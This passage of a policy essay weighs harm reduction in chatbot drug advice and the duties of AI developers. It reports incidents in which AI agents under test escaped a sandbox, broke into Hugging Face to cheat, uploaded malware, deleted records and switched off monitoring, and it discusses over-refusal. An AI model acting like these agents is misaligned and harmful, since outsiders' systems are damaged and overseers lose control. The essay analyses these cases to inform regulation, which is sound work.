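2. If it refuses, they will turn to online forums, TikTok or friends who know less.
3. Accurate advice would make them safer without persuading many others to take the drugs.

A blanket refusal can cause harm even though the chatbot has said nothing dangerous. The chatbot should not help anyone buy or make illegal drugs, but it should refuse only the most dangerous questions about drug use, such as what dose to take of a combination that could stop someone's breathing. Even then, it should explain the danger, describe the signs of an overdose and say where to get help. The pharmacist cases offer some legal support for this approach. ChatGPT did not follow it with Sam Nelson.

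Supporters of this argument admit that no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go next, or whether they end up better or worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a risky drug combination. If it refuses, 100 give up and 900 go ahead with a 2% chance of serious harm, so 18 are hurt. If it instead gives good advice that halves the risk, but all 1,000 go ahead, 10 are hurt. If the advice lowers the risk only to 1.9%, 19 are hurt, and refusing would be slightly better.

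*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios, nine of them about harm reduction. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of Xanax left, their psychiatrist has retired and nobody else will prescribe it. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for cutting down in all five graded replies, but gave one every time when the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist.

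In the five models that could be compared, replies to patients left out more of what was needed than replies to doctors. But the test is limited because Gringras chose cases where caution and helpfulness conflict, and the two versions differed in more than the asker's job. Claude also told the patient how to seek a temporary prescription, which was sensible because ten days is too short to stop the drug safely. The scores rate only the replies and don't measure what would have happened to a real patient.

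Developers can train models to do something between refusing and complying. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer safe. Older training focused on whether to accept or refuse a request. GPT-5, released about two months after Nelson died, was trained the new way. OpenAI reports that it was both safer and more helpful than the earlier model o3 on questions with harmless and harmful uses.

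A partial answer can also be the worst option. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested three models on questions about eating disorders and found replies that began with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then gave diet advice that was often unsafe. One model, Qwen, was much more likely to help when the user falsely claimed professional authority. A hospital that deploys a chatbot can verify which users are its doctors, but a model on a public website has no way to check such a claim.

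*Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes between refusing to help a suicidal user with self-harm and refusing to engage with them at all. Most people who mention suicide are expressing distress, so a chatbot that ends the conversation may cut them off when they most need contact. The developer has to train the model to make this distinction, while the deployer can add local crisis numbers and staff who can take over the conversation.

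### Preparing for misuse

Society can also prepare for people who misuse AI to hurt others. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that developers can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, so governments and businesses should reduce the damage those capabilities can do. For instance, a hospital can prepare for cyberattacks by patching its software, keeping backups and rehearsing how to work without computers.

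Only the first justification for harm reduction, that governments cannot eliminate the supply, applies to AI-assisted hacking. No government can recall an open-weight model that makes hacking easier, but reasonable people agree that hacking a hospital is unacceptable. Fixing vulnerable software also protects the attacker's target rather than the person taking the risk, whom a needle exchange protects.

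AI can help find software flaws before attackers do. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a competition for systems that repair software automatically. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

A software patch protects only the computers that have it installed. Microsoft patched the main flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack began in May 2017, but it still disrupted at least 80 English hospital trusts. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can study what changed and target anyone who hasn't installed it. Naloxone similarly helps fewer people when pharmacies don't stock it.

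A developer that releases a model with strong hacking skills can leave others to fund and carry out most of the preparation for it. Taxpayers funded DARPA's competition, volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and hospitals pay their own technicians. Lawmakers could require developers to pay into a repair fund or to give defenders access to a model some weeks before everyone else. Either requirement would give developers some reason to consider the burden on others before release.

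### Which AI risks suit harm reduction

Harm reduction works best when someone can see the harm happening, people can learn from it because it happens repeatedly, the victim or society can recover from it, and someone in a position to act wants to avoid it.

| AI risk | Repeated | Visible | Recoverable | Who wants to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drug advice | Yes | Often, in the conversation | Usually, but some users die | The user |
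| Dependence on a companion chatbot | Yes | Gradually | Usually | The user, though the design may weaken the wish to stop |
| Hacking with AI help | Yes | Sometimes months late | Usually, with good backups | The target |
| A pandemic started with AI help | Possibly only once | Yes, but perhaps after it has spread | Perhaps not | Almost everyone except the attacker |
| An AI agent escaping during a developer's tests | Yes, so far | Sometimes only to the developer | So far | The developer, and outsiders who may not know about the test |

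Harm reduction suits drug advice best and ordinary hacking reasonably well. Vaccines, masks and early detection could save many lives in a pandemic, so they are worth having whatever developers do. But they would help only after someone had released the disease, so they are a poor substitute for preventing the attack.

An escaped AI agent is harder to prepare for than a virus or a contaminated needle. Other companies can repair their systems, but they can't know which weakness the next model will find. A sufficiently capable model might also work around their defences on purpose, which a virus or a needle can't do.

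### Five questions about harm reduction

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? Needle exchanges and careful chatbot answers both assume that it does, and that the customer would accept help. Software repairs also protect people from an agent that nobody told to attack them, provided that it uses a flaw someone has already fixed.

2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? Staff at a consumption site can see someone stop breathing. A chatbot knows only what the user types, and a hospital may not know that its software has a flaw until an attacker uses it.

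3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? Harm reduction services mostly can't change the drug, so they change the conditions in which people take it. AI developers can change the model's answers as well, which gives them less excuse for leaving the work to public services.

4. Is one failure survivable? Naloxone can give the same person several more chances. Oregon could reverse its law after three years, though not the deaths in between. Preparation can make some disasters survivable, but nobody should rely on it for a disaster that might leave no one to carry out the plan.

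5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? This is the best argument for harm reduction, because people who can easily find a worse source gain little from a refusal. It applies to common questions about drugs. It is much weaker for rare expertise in making a biological weapon, where a refusal may be the only serious obstacle.

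## Risks that only the developer can prevent

Most alcohol laws deal with what happens after a drink leaves the brewery. But in October 1814 a huge vat of beer burst at a London brewery, and the flood killed eight people nearby. About an hour earlier, an employee had noticed that an iron hoop had slipped off the vat, but a supervisor thought it would do no harm. No publican or drinker could have prevented the deaths, because the beer was still in the brewery's vat.

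Some harm from AI may be similar. The argument that certain duties can't pass downstream has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms happen before a model has any deployer or user.
2. Others happen under ordinary use, through faults that a deployer can't detect or correct.
3. A duty prevents little when the party that owes it has no control over the danger.
4. So the duties to prevent these harms belong to the developer.

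All of these harms are intrinsic risks because they come from the model, not from a customer's carelessness or malice. The argument allows deployers to have other duties. It does assume that the developer can prevent the harm. A brewery can tighten a hoop, but AI developers can't always prevent harm because none of them knows how to find every fault in a model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and were trying to cheat.

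According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents had found a way onto the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some unauthorised access around that time. The events that led to the attack began on 8 July, and agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The investigation that uncovered the attack began on 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network. The company told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

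An internal research prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release, did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that customers get in order to measure the models' full abilities. The prototype had no customers to notice a problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol's customers had no part in the test.

California is suing OpenAI, partly for public nuisance. Its Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before it, that agents had escaped. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its published account OpenAI says its own security team found the activity. In both versions, the break-in had ended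 days before OpenAI found out.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, but only after the agents had got in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced access keys, tightened its controls, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their own keys.

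The software's maker could have fixed the flaw the agents used to escape, but no one knew about it until the agents found it. OpenAI chose to run the test, and could have postponed it, run it on computers with no route to the internet, or stopped it when the early signals appeared. The case strongly supports the first premise, even if California fails to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### Four incidents involving Claude

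Anthropic described four other attacks, all during hacking tests, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude was told that it had no internet access and was asked to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. But a configuration error had left Claude with internet access, and it attacked real systems.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python programs with their components. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
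- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

No customer was involved here either, but Anthropic was not the only company that could have prevented the harm. Irregular, an outside partner named in Anthropic's first report, had built all four tests. Anthropic believes none of the attacks would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that those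 testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

A duty to contain dangerous tests should therefore apply to outside testers as well as developers. This changes the argument only slightly, because a tester is not a customer, and the developer decides who gets a model without its safeguards. Anthropic now requires its partners to meet security standards before they get such a model.

### Faults that a deployer can't find

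The Claude incidents are also some evidence for the second premise. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. A small business that buys access to a model has no training records and far fewer conversations to study, so it would be even less likely to find such a fault.

Anthropic later replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers added clues suggesting that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But when they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. The two experiments used different clues, so they don't show exactly how the models compare. Still, a deployer's careful instructions might work well with one model and poorly with the next, and the deployer would have no way to tell in advance.

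Correcting the fault is also mainly the developer's job. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it thinks changes in training probably helped. Developers can't simply remove such faults when they learn of them, as the remaining 30% shows.

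This evidence is weaker for ordinary use than for testing. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely to appear when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released products have extra safeguards. If the allegation is true, the agent that hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class would be a better example of ordinary use. The research group METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only some of these would count as ordinary use.

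Sometimes a deployer can detect a fault but not repair it. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means that the doctor suspects an infection. A hospital could discover the problem by comparing alerts with diagnoses, and could switch the tool off, but it was up to Epic to redesign it.

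### What deployers can limit

A deployer does not have to understand a fault to limit the damage it does. Consider a travel company that uses an AI agent to rebook passengers when an airline cancels their flights. The company decides on three things:

- Permissions: the agent can read a passenger's booking but can't see anyone else's.
- Tools: it can use the company's own booking system but can't browse the web or run programs.
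- Human approval: an employee has to confirm any refund above $500.

If the model has a hidden tendency to cheat when a task is impossible, the travel company's limits stop it from hacking an airline to free up a seat. The company can set these limits better than the developer can, because the developer doesn't know which refunds are normal. Such limits are the best reason to give deployers real duties even when the fault is in the model.

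But each limit has a weakness. Approval works badly when almost every request is harmless. If the employee sees 500 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about every 20 days, after thousands of correct clicks on "approve". Permissions fail when the job requires dangerous ones. An agent that repairs a bank's software must be able to change it, and a subtle error may look exactly like a repair. Limits on tools depend on the system that enforces them, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped from a system OpenAI built to confine them.

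### The case for defences downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety depends mostly on how people use AI, and that regulators are therefore right to concentrate on use instead of development. Much of their argument concerns misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Each step of the fraud may look innocent, and only the criminal's software contains the whole plan. A model that refused every suspicious request would be useless to honest people, but a more permissive one would still help criminals.

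Narayanan and Kapoor compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies that sell materials for biological research can screen their buyers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse some requests deters casual offenders, and they support rules that make developers more transparent.

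They extend the argument to models that act against their users' wishes. They argue that a business wouldn't let an AI system control anything important until it had proved reliable at less important work. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be switched off and redesigned. They regard a catastrophe caused by such a model as speculative, and note that strengthening computer networks would protect against both these models and malicious people.

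### Replies to the case

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about misuse. Their view is compatible with the argument for developers' duties, which concerns harm that nobody intended.

The account of how businesses come to trust AI is less convincing after July, when OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without permission. This happened during one of the tests that are supposed to show how dangerous a model is before anyone relies on it. A business that delays adopting a model can therefore still be harmed by another company's tests.

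The attack also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hugging Face's own defences worked, and it used open-source AI models to reconstruct the attack, which fits their argument that defenders need powerful models too. The agents in these incidents also had narrow goals. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond completing its exercise, so the incidents are poor evidence that AI systems are seeking power. But an agent with a narrow goal can still harm outsiders, for example by deleting their records.

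The remaining disagreement is mostly about cost. A few laboratories can probably secure their tests for less than everyone else would spend defending against attacks from those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that companies need most of this protection anyway, because human criminals attack them too. Both points can be true. Companies should strengthen their networks, but developers should still keep their tests from adding to the attacks.

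Other critics object to rules that single out models by size or cost. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put heavier duties on frontier developers. KQED quotes his warning that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The criticism is fair because smaller models can also be dangerous and training costs keep falling. It is a reason to change the threshold or add other criteria, such as how well a model can hack, but a deployer still couldn't contain a test it didn't know about.

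One could also object to the third premise, because a deployer that doesn't control a model might still influence its developer through a contract. A large bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer shared its test results, and making the bank liable for the model's faults would give it a reason to demand them. But a florist lacks that bargaining power, and Hugging Face had no contract that let it supervise OpenAI's tests.

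### The duties that follow

The argument supports five duties for developers:

- Test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before using it widely or releasing it.
- Contain those tests so that a failure can't reach outsiders.
- Report serious incidents, including those that happen in tests.
- Control how the company's own staff and systems use its models.
- Tell deployers about faults the developer knows of, including those it finds after release.

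A law that requires developers to test their models should also require secure test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running safety tests when their models attacked outsiders, and both had deliberately removed safeguards to get accurate results. Without the second requirement, the law could cause more accidents by increasing the number of such tests.

Incident reports also help little if nobody looks for incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January attack. It later searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have made it search sooner.

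Outsiders also need enough access to check what a company reports. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack. But the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded, and their study covered only 18 days, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic has promised METR wider access, including to employees and to records from other periods. Both arrangements were voluntary, so a company with more to hide could refuse.

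Rules for internal deployment cover a developer's use of its own model inside the company, such as letting agents write code or run experiments. The company is then the developer, deployer and user, so no separate business can warn of problems. Boone reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress warnings and switch off monitoring. A travel company's limits on permissions, tools and approvals also make sense inside a laboratory, but there the developer has to impose them on itself.

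Employees may be the only people who can see when it doesn't. Legal protection for whistleblowers is therefore especially useful here.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1bn of damage. The plan must cover internal use of models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

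SB 53 addresses the danger that a model can pose before release. But it lets companies write their own plans and does not require them to hire an outside auditor. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. Mission Local reports that a state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED gives two reasons: the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

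It makes sense to exempt tests from reporting, because a developer that deliberately tries to make a model deceive its testers shouldn't have to report every success to the state. But that reason doesn't apply when a test damages another company's systems.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill might have brought the facts to the state sooner, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the danger in time. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

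The law's ban on misleading the public may be more useful than its reporting rule. The ban covers materially false statements by developers about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own plans (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). However, legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, a tiny sum for a frontier developer. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which may leave some of the people who run tests unprotected.

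*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The state trusts developers to design their own precautions and then checks what they say. The report still recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This seems the most urgent fix, since the law's first major test produced no compulsory report. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

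### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that both states put these duties only on developers, which fits the argument about control. Both states dropped compulsory outside audits from their bills before the bills became law, but Illinois has since passed a law that requires such audits.

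| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with full enforcement from August 2026 |
| Harm covered | More than 50 people seriously hurt, or $1bn of damage | A similarly high threshold | Also disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
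| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | The same | The AI Act doesn't require one |

New York's shorter deadline helps only with incidents that its definition covers. According to CSIS, EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws, and it can be extended to a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which treats a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model as a reportable incident. An attack like the one in July would fit that definition much more easily than California's.

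The EU's AI Act is weak on internal deployment because its duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests that a model doesn't count as on the market if it is used purely internally, isn't essential to a service for others, and doesn't affect anyone's rights. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell might therefore fall outside the rules, although anyone it harmed could argue that it affected their rights. The Act would more easily cover GPT-5.6 Sol where OpenAI sells it in Europe.

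The EU's rule on telling deployers about faults is better than SB 53's, because it requires model providers to keep the information they give downstream firms up to date. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially changed model, so a developer that finds a fault six months later may not have to mention it until the next release.

### Once the weights are public

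An open-weight developer can contain its tests as carefully as any other developer, but it loses almost all control over the model once people have downloaded it. By the third premise, a legal duty to withdraw the model or repair every copy would then prevent little harm. The developer's main duties therefore have to apply before release.

After release, the developer can still publish a warning about a fault and offer a corrected version, though people who like the old one may keep using it. Sites that host downloads, such as Hugging Face, can remove or label a dangerous model, which would stop casual users but not someone who already has a copy. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model.

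Publishing the weights also gives deployers more control. A skilled firm can examine the model's inner workings, retrain it to reduce a fault, and keep using a tested version that the developer cannot change. Such a firm takes on part of the developer's role and should take on some of the developer's duties. Most small businesses lack the staff to do this, so they would still depend on warnings from others.

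Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because countless open models are already available and many come from abroad. For those models, Narayanan and Kapoor's defences are most of the protection left. They favour open models because wide access prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but they admit that the same policy would be dangerous if AI systems did become uncontrollable. No rule avoids that conflict, so the last decision before release deserves more scrutiny for an open-weight model than for one the developer can still switch off.

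### Five questions about developers' duties

1. Does a customer's act trigger the harm? It didn't in any of the test incidents. With a hidden fault, a customer's request may set off the harm, but the request can be as innocent as asking for a place in a class.

2. Can the duty-holder see a warning sign? OpenAI had early signals and Anthropic had a record of the January attack, but neither company recognised what it had in time. Developers are better placed than anyone else to look, which is different from being sure to find something.

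3. Can the duty-holder refuse the customer or change the product? There may be no customer to refuse, but a developer can cancel a test, restrict internal use or retrain the model. If it can't find a fault or contain the model, it can decide not to run it.

4. Is one failure survivable? Hugging Face recovered, and legislators can amend SB 53. Laws that require reports only after many injuries or $1bn of damage waste these smaller failures, which are the ones that lawmakers can learn from safely.

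5. Can blocked users go elsewhere? Secure testing blocks no users, but it does slow the developer down. OpenAI said that its new controls after the attack came at the cost of faster research. If only one company accepts that cost, a less careful rival may overtake it, so the duty works best when it binds all of them.
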